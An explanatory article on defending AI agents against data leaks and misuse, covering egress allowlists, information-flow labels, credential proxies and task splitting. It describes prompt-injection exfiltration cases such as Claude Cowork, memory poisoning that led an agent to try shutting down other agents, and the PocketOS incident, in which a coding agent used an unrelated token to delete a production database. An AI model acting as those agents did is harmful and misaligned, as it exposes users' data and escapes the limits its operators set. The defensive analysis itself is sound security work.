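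For GitHub, the company can start with OpenShell's read-only setting, which permits the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, and then add permission to create issues in one project. These rules need testing. An example in NVIDIA's documentation permits new issues at an address with one segment fewer than GitHub uses, so it would block legitimate requests. Users would soon report that mistake, but they are unlikely to report a rule that permits too much.

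Ready-made lists save work but are much broader than a list made for one agent. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in the optional "common dependencies" set for the cloud version of Codex, including google.com, azure.com and github.com, while the agent in the table needs five permanent entries. Every extra domain adds services that could carry data out. Data could also leave through the five entries, since even an approved service may accept uploads to an attacker's account.

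Once the list covers the normal tasks, the company switches the proxy to enforcement, so that it refuses any destination not on the list. Someone still has to decide whether to add new destinations as the need arises. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks some outright, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also tracks how often the network rules block a request or prompt for approval, to see where they need adjusting. A small company could have one engineer review the refusals each week, as long as that engineer doesn't simply approve whatever the agent asks for.

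Temporary permissions easily become permanent. In Claude Code, answering "Yes" to a request for a new host allows it for the rest of the session, but "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule that applies in later sessions. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, a classifier reviews the list along with the command, and any permission ends when the command does. This handles expiry well, but the classifier that makes the decision can make mistakes.

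Each exception a person approves should have an owner, a reason and an end date. Under a neighbouring NIST control, SC-7(4), organizations should record why each exception is needed and how long it will last, and remove exceptions that no longer have a reason. In the example, access to the documentation site ends after two weeks unless someone renews it. Deleting the rule may not close a connection that is already open. OpenShell applies a new policy to the next connection or the next request it inspects, but doesn't interrupt a raw data stream already in progress. The company should therefore also restart the sandbox when an important permission expires.

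### What three products do by default

Codex, Claude Code and OpenShell can all enforce an allowlist, but their default settings differ. The table follows the makers' documentation as of June 2026 for Codex, October 2026 for Claude Code and May 2026 for OpenShell.

| | Codex on a user's machine | Claude Code | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Sandbox on, network off | Sandbox off | Sandbox on, with only the destinations in its policy open |
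| Main change a user can make | Turning on the network gives unrestricted access unless the proxy feature is also on | Turning on the sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed domains | Adding destinations to the policy |
| Unlisted destination | Refused when the proxy is on | Usually a question to the user; refused in strict mode | Refused and logged |
| Outside these network rules | Connectors, browser tools | Web-fetching tool, local connectors | Model traffic through OpenShell's own address |

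OpenShell comes closest to SC-7(5) because it blocks every connection that its policy doesn't list. A company still needs to check the built-in policy, since any destination listed there is open from the start.

Codex also blocks outbound traffic by default, at least for the commands it runs. If a user turns on the network without the separate proxy feature, those commands get unrestricted access. With the proxy on, Codex permits no outside destination until someone adds one. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, that also starts with the network off. Turning the network on there gives full access unless the profile includes domain rules. In either system, a company should set up the domain rules before anyone enables the network.

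Claude Code doesn't meet SC-7(5) when first installed. It relies on permission rules and approvals, and an approved command can reach whatever the user's machine can reach. With the sandbox on, access to unlisted hosts depends on the permission mode. If the user has turned off all permission prompts, sandboxed commands can connect to those hosts unless the strict allowlist or an administrator's equivalent is on. By default, Claude can also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. A company that wants a firm boundary has to turn on the sandbox, make the allowlist strict, disable those reruns, and set Claude Code not to start if the sandbox is unavailable. Administrators can set all of this centrally so that developers can't undo it.

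Even then, Claude Code's web-fetching tool and local connectors remain outside the sandbox. To cover them, a company has to isolate the whole program. Anthropic publishes an example container for this, with a default-deny firewall, and advises anyone who runs Claude Code without permission prompts to do so in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that encloses the entire process.

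## Preventing leaks through permitted destinations

An allowlist controls which servers an agent can contact, but not what the agent does once connected. A coding agent needs github.com to fetch code, but anyone with an account can also post comments, issues and whole public repositories there. Anthropic learned from a damaging experience to treat an allowlist entry as a grant of capability rather than a filter on destinations, because every function available at a permitted domain can be misused. Even without an attacker, an agent asking for help with a bug might paste a private log into a public issue.

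Tran and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, saying that connection rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. They propose giving the agent a revocable permission for each task, specifying the destination, type of data and purpose. Most products don't yet support permissions that specify all three, but several can restrict more than the domain.

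### The Claude Cowork case

Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork that an agent can leak files through a permitted domain. Cowork's egress proxy let the agent's virtual machine reach only listed domains, including api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs in order to work. That domain serves all of Anthropic's customers and stores files for them. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in a document could lead Claude to upload the user's files to another customer's account (summarized in Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, and the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

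Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers found the weakness in another Claude product in October 2025, and that PromptArmor accused Anthropic of acknowledging it without fixing it. According to SC Media, security researcher Johann Rehberger, who described a similar attack on Claude, said that the upload function accepted up to 30 MB at once and that an attacker could send several files.

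Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those carrying the session's own token, so a request with another customer's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. It has to run inside the virtual machine because the information about which token belongs to the session is available only there. Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. However, an agent with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

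The fix covers only Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *Web tools*, a guide for administrators of its desktop app, warns that if a permitted host serves many organizations, as a cloud provider's does, commands in the agent's shell can still use it with any account's credentials. The list of permitted hosts also doesn't apply to some traffic. Web searches run at the model provider or in the desktop app, and a command-line tool that comes with a plugin can reach any host the plugin declares.

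### Narrowing what a destination accepts

Restricting the type of request is often the easiest step. The cloud version of Codex, like OpenShell, can limit an agent to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. GitHub lets administrators of its Copilot coding agent limit a firewall entry to one path, so the agent can reach one project's packages on a shared server but not another's. Such rules block ordinary uploads and public posts. They also block legitimate submissions and a few requests that aren't submissions, such as git downloads over HTTPS, which use POST.

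Method and path rules need a proxy that decrypts traffic, or a tool that applies them before encryption. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), the read-only mode of Codex's local proxy turns off SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying connections of any kind, because the proxy can't tell what passes through an encrypted tunnel. Coverage can also be incomplete. GitHub's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not to setup steps or servers that connect the agent to other tools, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. For agents that work through a browser, Rashidi describes a system called ceLLMate that restricts web requests instead of clicks, because anything that changes a site's data must eventually reach its servers as a request.

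Binding requests to one account, as Anthropic did, still allows uploads, but only to the company's own account. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and recognize the right credential for each service. It will also block legitimate work that uses a second account, such as a client's. A proxy can also add the credential itself, so the agent never holds it. Neither version prevents leaks if the company's account can publish publicly, so the account's permissions need narrowing as well.

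An agent that only installs packages can use a read-only mirror instead of the public registry. The mirror is an internal server that holds copies of packages and accepts no uploads from the agent. Because the company runs the mirror, it doesn't need to decrypt the traffic, but someone has to maintain the server, and new or rare packages may be missing. The company must also remove the public registry from the allowlist. In Claude Science, another Anthropic product, setting up a Python mirror removes the public Python hosts but leaves GitHub and npm, the JavaScript registry, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*. A user can add the removed hosts back in the settings.

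Even a read-only request can leak data, because a web address can contain information. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. OpenAI therefore keeps a list of addresses that its web crawler has found. ChatGPT opens those freely but treats an address it has just composed as unsafe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* judges that this makes attacks more complex without solving the problem. Anthropic's chat product similarly limits its fetch tool to addresses that the user typed or a search returned. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Ayush Paul found a loophole in this rule.

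A stricter option is to let the agent browse only cached pages. In ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, browsing uses only copies that OpenAI already holds, so no live request leaves its network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. A hidden instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Lockdown Mode*. The mode also makes ChatGPT much less useful. It disables agent mode and deep research entirely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, which also quotes OpenAI's warning that connected apps may still leak data. Cached pages are probably good enough for background reading, but they won't work for checking current prices or filling in a form.

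A domain rule does very little for email and chat, since messages to colleagues and strangers go through the same server. A company can instead give the agent a sending tool with the recipients fixed in its settings, such as one internal channel or the customer who opened the case. An injected instruction then can't add an address, but the agent also can't copy in a colleague who knows the answer. The tool checks the recipient before the message is encrypted, so this control needs no decrypting proxy. It only works if the agent has no other route to the mail server. Group channels need an extra check because people join and leave. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes a sample policy for Teams chat that looks up a channel's current members before the agent posts.

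Finally, software can inspect the content of what the agent is about to send. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which detects when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Inspection has to happen before the request goes out because, as Anthropic notes, the log afterwards records only a successful, authorized call. Inspection lets most traffic through, but the software must be able to read the traffic, and it can miss leaks or flag harmless requests. In Anthropic's phishing test, the instructions had Claude encode the credentials before sending them, so a scanner looking for the usual credential patterns might have found nothing.

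Rashidi describes a filter that reduces the detail in an outgoing message to what the task requires, instead of passing or blocking the whole message. It substantially cut the number of successful attacks in hundreds of simulations. The paper on this filter was the only one about network egress control among the 39 in Rashidi's survey, so there is still little research on this kind of filtering.

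### Labels that travel with the data

All these controls assess a request by its destination, form or content, but not by where the content came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Information-flow control tracks the origin of each piece of data with a label. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, and a policy engine outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. The idea is much older than language models, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work by Denning from 1976.

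Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The integrity part marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its sources is. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. Someone may read a result only if they could read every source, so the lists combine by intersection:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

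If Ann, Bob and Cho may read one document and Bob, Cho and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Cho. Two rules use the labels. The agent can take a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if trusted data led to it. Data can go only to recipients who are all permitted to read it (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers).

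Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

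Separating the two models isn't enough without the tags. An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data it uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of altering a recipient's address or a file name.

In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, the planner chooses one step at a time instead of following a plan fixed in advance. It can read any tool result that wouldn't make the label on its context more restrictive. FIDES hides other results in variables, which the planner can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents.

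### One email task, step by step

Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarize the latest three emails about sales and send the summary to Priya. Priya sent the first email to Alex alone, and Marco sent the second to both of them. A supplier also sent the third to both of them, and it contains a hidden instruction to forward the summary to an outside address. The table follows the task through FIDES under a policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message.

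| Data or action | Integrity | Permitted readers | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's request, naming Priya | Trusted | Anyone | The planner reads it |
| The three emails | Untrusted | Alex, Priya | FIDES stores them in a variable, and the planner sees only its name |
| The quarantined model's summary | Untrusted | Alex, Priya | FIDES stores it in a second variable |
| Sending the summary to Priya | Call and recipient trusted, text untrusted | Alex, Priya | The policy allows it |

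The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The instruction could still make the summary false, so Priya shouldn't rely on it for anything important. If Alex had told the agent to send the summary to whatever address the supplier's email gave, the recipient would be untrusted, and the policy would block the call or require Alex's approval.

The labels can also prevent an honest mistake. If the agent tried to send the summary to Marco, the reader rule would stop it, because Marco was never allowed to read Priya's email. A fixed allowlist would not catch this, since Marco is a legitimate recipient for other messages. Microsoft gives a similar example, in which an agent clearing someone's inbox is about to tell a curious colleague the unpublished sales figures.

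CaMeL would handle Alex's task in much the same way, except that the privileged model would write all the steps before the system opened any email. Text in the emails could then influence which branch of the program runs but couldn't add a new one. This is very secure but works poorly for open-ended requests, such as dealing with whatever the emails ask for. FIDES partly solves this by limiting the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so an attacker could use it only to choose between two outcomes. A policy might therefore let the answer influence an important action even if it comes from untrusted text.

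In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks and attacks, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when Costa and colleagues switched on suitable policies. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the same benchmark, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Both designs reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. CaMeL also checks each call only when the agent is about to make it, so a long task can fail at its last step. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before it runs and sends any violation back to the model to repair, though it may reject some safe plans.

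### Where labels fail

The guarantees depend on accurate labels. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which is the opposite of default-deny. Labels can also be too crude. GitHub's connector marks everything in private repositories as trusted, although an employee may have pasted hostile text into one. Labels that are too strict make the agent less convenient to use, because once untrusted text enters its context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone removes the text.

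Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. The first agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The second put a summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the details to an outsider. A version that sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels fixed the problem. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the new version. Such failures therefore seem rare in ordinary tests, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

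Leaks are harder to prevent when the user has been deceived. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, so a rule against untrusted influence would have let Anthropic's phishing prompt through. Microsoft's sample Teams policy has the same weakness by design, since it allows any message that arises from trusted data, even if some channel members lack permission to read the content, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. The reader rule would have blocked the theft if the credentials file had been labeled, because the outside address wasn't a permitted reader. A company worried about phishing should therefore apply the reader rule to trusted requests too, and send exceptions to someone other than the requesting user.

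Agents with a shell are also hard to cover, because one command can read a file and send it somewhere before any label changes. Microsoft's experimental version for GitHub's command-line agent doesn't yet cover all tools. For such agents, labels work best when added to the sandbox and the egress proxy.

### Does it matter that some channel always remains?

Filtering can't stop every leak, because any agent that can affect the outside world can signal to it. Lampson's program could leak data through a customer's bill, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't stop an observer from learning something from the order and timing of an agent's tool calls or the size of network packets. They consider closing those channels too restrictive, because it would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential.

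But channels differ greatly in how much data they can carry. If each of the online shop's 200,000 customer records is 200 bytes, the whole database is 40 MB, which would fit into two uploads of the size Rehberger described. Through a channel that carries 100 bytes per request, the same theft would take 400,000 requests, far more than a rate limit needs to allow. Narrowing a channel lowers the rate r in the bound on the loss and gives someone time to notice the theft. The filtering is therefore well worth having for bulk data, even though it is incomplete.

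It protects short secrets much less well. A 32-character key fits in one of those requests, and an agent could leak a 256-bit encryption key through 256 yes-or-no choices. No realistic filter on a useful channel will reliably stop that. Passwords, access keys and encryption keys should therefore stay where the agent can't read them, even if every destination on its allowlist looks harmless.

Some agents need a short secret to do their job, however. An agent that drafts a takeover offer, for example, has to know the price. The company should keep untrusted text out of that session and let the agent send only a draft that a person reads first.

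## Separating the resources each agent can reach

Even if an agent can't read a password or access key, it may still be able to use the account that the secret opens. Network rules limit which servers an agent can contact, but what it can do there depends on its credentials. For example, a coding agent allowed to contact only one code host could still change every repository the company owns if its token grants write access to them all.

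Many companies start with broad credentials because they are the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its identity specialists, describes people giving agents their own logins and developers giving them API keys that never expire. An API key is a password that one program uses with another, and anyone with a copy can use it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that many agent frameworks tell developers to store these keys unencrypted in environment variables, where an agent with a shell can often read them. These practices are riskier with agents than with ordinary software because agents look for ways around obstacles. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

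### From a shared login to a token for one task

A company can start by giving each agent an identity separate from its user's and other agents'. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber security agencies, recommends unique cryptographic keys for each agent and a registry of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. Logs then show which agent acted, and staff can shut off one agent without stopping the others.

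A separate identity creates a new problem if the agent has more access than the people instructing it. A junior employee could ask the agent to do something that the employee has no permission to do, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Podala Narasimha recommends exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The service then permits only what both of them may do:

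permitted actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

If Ann can read and approve invoices, and the agent can read invoices and send reminders, then when the agent works for Ann, it can only read invoices.

The token should also cover only the current task and expire when the task ends. If the online shop replaced its 90-day token with a 15-minute one, a thief working at the agent's pace could copy at most 750 customer records instead of all 200,000. If the token also covered only a single customer, the thief could copy just one. NIST also points to DPoP, a standard that requires whoever presents a token to prove they hold a matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

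The main standards for narrow, short-lived tokens already exist, according to NIST, but official guidance on applying them to agents is unfinished. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that NIST's cybersecurity centre was still collecting comments on its agent identity project in November 2026 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"; NIST's blog post calls the same technology "AI").

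### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A credential proxy lets an agent use an account without holding the account's key. The agent sends the proxy a request without the key. The proxy checks which agent is calling and whether the policy permits the request. If it does, the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved to this arrangement for its hosted agents. In the original design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do, but this would have assumed that Claude couldn't do much with a limited token, which may stop being true as models improve.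 It now keeps most credentials in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them when Claude calls a tool. For Git, setup software configures the connection in advance, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token.

Two research systems also let an agent use a key without seeing it. *CapSeal* (2026) notes that ordinary secret managers can do this too, but only on the assumption that the program using the key is trustworthy. CapSeal treats the agent as untrusted and ties each permission to one session. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a commercial vault in which an agent names the service it wants and never receives a reusable credential. The agent completed its calls, and unrelated sites received no credentials. The developers tested their own product in their own account, and they note that deciding which actions to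 authorize is a separate problem. A hijacked agent can still ask a proxy to do anything the key allows, so the key needs narrow permissions even if nobody can steal it.

Separate credentials also make it easier to cut an agent off. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a narrower token for each session. Staff can revoke that token without logging the user out. If the agent had the user's password, staff would have to change the password to stop it, and they might hesitate because that would interrupt the user's work. Podala Narasimha's emergency procedure revokes the agent's identity at the gateway and in the cluster. This stops the agent from acting even if its process keeps running, provided it has no other route to the systems it controls.

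### Where to draw the lines

Mistakes in a test environment are harmless only if nothing there gives access to production, the live systems that customers use. Labelling databases "test" and "production" does not separate them if the same token opens both. The two environments need separate accounts, and each should reject the other's credentials. Podala Narasimha proposes letting agents make most changes in development without asking, requiring approval for changes in production, and forbidding deletions there. The cluster's control software enforces the ban on deletions, so it also applies to an agent that bypasses the gateway with a stolen token.

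Each customer's data and sandbox need to be separate from every other customer's. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If the access token identifies the customer, the database can limit results to that customer's rows, whatever the agent requests. A sandbox reused across customers could carry over files or hidden instructions from one to the next. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a container with temporary storage that is used only for that session.

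Many tasks need only read access, and Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can read a database but not change it. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete evidence as well as install software. For agents that need to change a system, Podala Narasimha suggests offering a tool that proposes the change for a person to review, alongside any tool that makes the change directly.

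Claude Cowork offers three levels of access to the folders a user shares with it:

| Access | A suitable use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Contracts and reference documents | The agent can leak or misreport what it reads |
| Read-write, no deletion | A folder where the agent adds reports | It could presumably still overwrite a good file with a bad one |
| Read-write | A working copy that someone can easily replace | It can destroy everything in the folder |

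Read-only access is the best default, and the no-delete option works well when the storage also keeps earlier versions of each file. Anthropic warns that a shortcut inside a shared folder can point outside it, so the software must find the file's real location before checking whether access is permitted.

Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete them. They belong in a separate account, preferably one where the backup program can add copies but not remove old ones. Someone should restore a copy from time to time to check that it works. Logs need similar protection, and the Australian guidance recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs.

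Agents working side by side each need their own credentials, working folders and memory. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks even the least important agent can use any credentials, files or memory it shares with the others.

### The PocketOS deletion

Several of these boundaries were missing on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names,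 but it could also delete storage, and a single call removed the production volume.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands. A model's explanation after the fact may not reflect what caused its behaviour, but the rules didn't prevent the deletion.

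Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The token the agent used had the broadest access available.

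A narrower token of that kind might still have been able to delete the database. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, and a token for managing the live site's domain names has to work in production. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domain names, which is close to what Crane later asked for.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that they were stored in the deleted volume and disappeared with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records,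 calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data.

Later retellings have changed some of the details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and then looked for the backups. But both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token and a single call that affected both the volume and the backups.

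Separation could have stopped the accident, or limited the damage, at several points:

| What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping the token in a proxy, or letting the agent read only the files for its task |
| A test task reached production | Leaving no production credentials within the agent's reach |
| A token for domain names deleted storage | Limiting the token to domain changes |
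| The deletion took effect at once | A waiting period, which Railway's dashboard already had |
| PocketOS lost access to its recent backups | Keeping recent copies in an account the token couldn't open |

Keeping the token away from the agent would probably have been the easiest fix for PocketOS, because Railway would not have had to change anything. Railway has since added a 48-hour waiting period to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

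### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti's design for a healthcare technology company combines several of these separations in four layers. Each agent runs in gVisor, a sandbox that puts a second kernel between the agent and the machine's real one. A credential proxy runs beside each agent, and an allowlist limits where the agent can connect. The fourth layer labels incoming text to show who sent it and which parts are untrusted. Maiti considers the labels the most brittle layer, since they work only if the model follows them.

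The sandbox seems to add little overhead. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading files in sequence takes about 20 to 40 percent longer.

An audit on 11 March 2026 showed why the company needed a credential proxy. One agent's machine had 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and cloud credentials, in its shell startup file. On that machine and one other, any program could read the agent's main configuration file, where the framework keeps its credentials. A third machine had a cloud key in its shell startup file. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day, but less serious problems remained in files on two machines. Six of the nine machines had no significant findings.

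There is much less evidence that the four-layer design works. Maiti's abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls the version with gVisor, credential proxies and individual allowlists the "current migration target". The newest machine setup that Maiti describes still kept credentials in files, though with tighter permissions. The audit therefore shows that scanning can find exposed keys, but it doesn't test whether the proxy would protect them. The paper also refers to 90 days of hardening, but its dates cover only 36 days, from 3 February to the audit.

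Maiti reports no test attacks on the finished system. Instead, the paper matches the system's defences to 11 case studies from another team's experiments with similar agents, and counts nine as directly covered. The correct count seems to be eight, because the paper also describes one case as partly covered, one as out of scope and one as harmless. Even a complete match would show only that the design addresses known attacks, not that it stops them.

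The audit program also weakens the separation it checks. It is an AI agent with login access to all nine machines, so an attacker who hijacked it could reach all of them. Maiti acknowledges the problem, restricts the audit agent's cloud account and keeps its activity logs where it can't change them. An ordinary scanning program would probably be safer, since searching for exposed keys and checking file permissions doesn't require a language model.

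### Splitting one agent into a reader and a writer

The online shop's support agent reads messages from strangers and also pays refunds, so a persuasive message can influence the tool that pays out. The shop can divide the work between two agents with separate identities. The reader sees one customer's message and orders and can reply in that customer's chat, but it can't change an order or pay a refund. The writer can issue refunds, send replacements and cancel orders, but never sees the message. The reader sends it a form with three fields:

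| Field | Permitted values | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund, replacement, cancellation, pass to an employee | The value is one of these four |
| Order | One of the customer's recent orders | The order belongs to the customer who is logged in |
| Reason | Damaged, missing, wrong item, changed mind | The reason is on the list and fits the order's status |

Ordinary code outside both agents makes these checks. It takes the customer's identity from the shop's login system and the price and payment card from the order record. It also rejects a second refund for the same order. The reader cannot specify an amount or a different card.

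Suppose an attacker sends a message telling the reader to refund every order from the past month and send the customer list to an outside address. The reader's token doesn't give it access to the customer list, and the form has no field for one. If the customer has three recent orders, the reader can submit only 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 different forms, so the attacker can send the writer less than six bits of information per form. At $100 an order, the worst outcome is $300 in undeserved refunds, compared with $240,000 in four hours for the original agent. The shop should still keep its daily refund cap, because an attacker could open many accounts.

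The form can't handle unusual requests, such as dividing a refund between two cards, so an employee has to handle those. A comments field would cover more cases, but it would also carry the attacker's text to the writer. For requests this regular, the writer doesn't need to be an AI agent, and a short conventional program would be safer.

Some tasks need a model on both sides because the next step depends on judgement. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that explores untrusted material with one that takes the privileged actions. The exploring agent sees the other's current context and sends back only compact hints about what to do next. In tests on software engineering and multi-tool tasks, the pair prevented prompt injection attacks and completed more work than earlier ways of separating privileges. But a hint can express much more than a form with 48 possibilities,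 so an attacker who designs an injection to pass as a plausible hint might do better.

Podala Narasimha proposes a similar split for agents that manage servers. A reader summarizes logs, and a planner that never sees the raw logs proposes a repair. If a hidden instruction in a log leads the planner to propose shutting down a service, the gateway blocks the request. If the gateway let it through, the cluster's control software would block it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well this works, but because the two checks are independent, one faulty rule doesn't defeat the design.

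### How the split can come undone

A shared service can undo the separation between two agents. If the shop's reader and writer use the same credential proxy, and the proxy can't tell them apart, the reader can ask it to issue a refund. The proxy has to check the caller's identity on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a system that checks a support agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component and uses the old approvals to reach account functions. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

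Text can bypass the form through shared memory. If the reader saves a note claiming that a customer is entitled to automatic refunds, and the writer later loads it, the attacker's words reach the writer unchecked. Maiti recounts an experiment in which an outsider persuaded an agent to keep its rules in an online document that the outsider could edit. Instructions added later led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to send unauthorized emails. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate memory for each agent and customer, with a record of every entry's source. People should review anything derived from untrusted text before it enters long-term memory, and be able to restore an earlier version.

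Agents may also trust each other too much. A sub-agent that reads a web page and returns a few facts can shield the main agent from hostile text. But Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust those facts more than the page itself because they came from within the same system. The main agent should therefore treat whatever the sub-agent sends as untrusted, even if it looks official.

The same caution applies when one agent delegates permissions to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, about 160 lines of code, that issues a short-lived token at each hand-off and can only narrow the permissions. It blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against the default setup, including use of a stolen token and takeover of a sub-agent. These were the researchers' own scenarios, so attackers who study the broker may find others that it does not block.

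A hijacked reader can also report an undamaged parcel as damaged, and the form will pass every check because the order is real and the reason is on the list. For expensive orders, the shop could require a photo or the returned item before paying.

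## Limiting how fast and how much an agent can act

Permissions determine what an agent may do, but not how many times. The online shop's support agent needs permission to correct delivery addresses, and that permission alone would let it overwrite the addresses on all 5,000 orders awaiting dispatch. Rate limits and quotas restrict how often it can use that permission.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which comes from network engineering. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997), an Internet standard for guaranteeing bandwidth, uses it. The limiter, a program outside the agent, keeps a count of tokens (unrelated to access tokens). The count starts at its maximum, B, and refills at a steady rate r. Each action uses one token, and an agent with none left can't act until the next one arrives.

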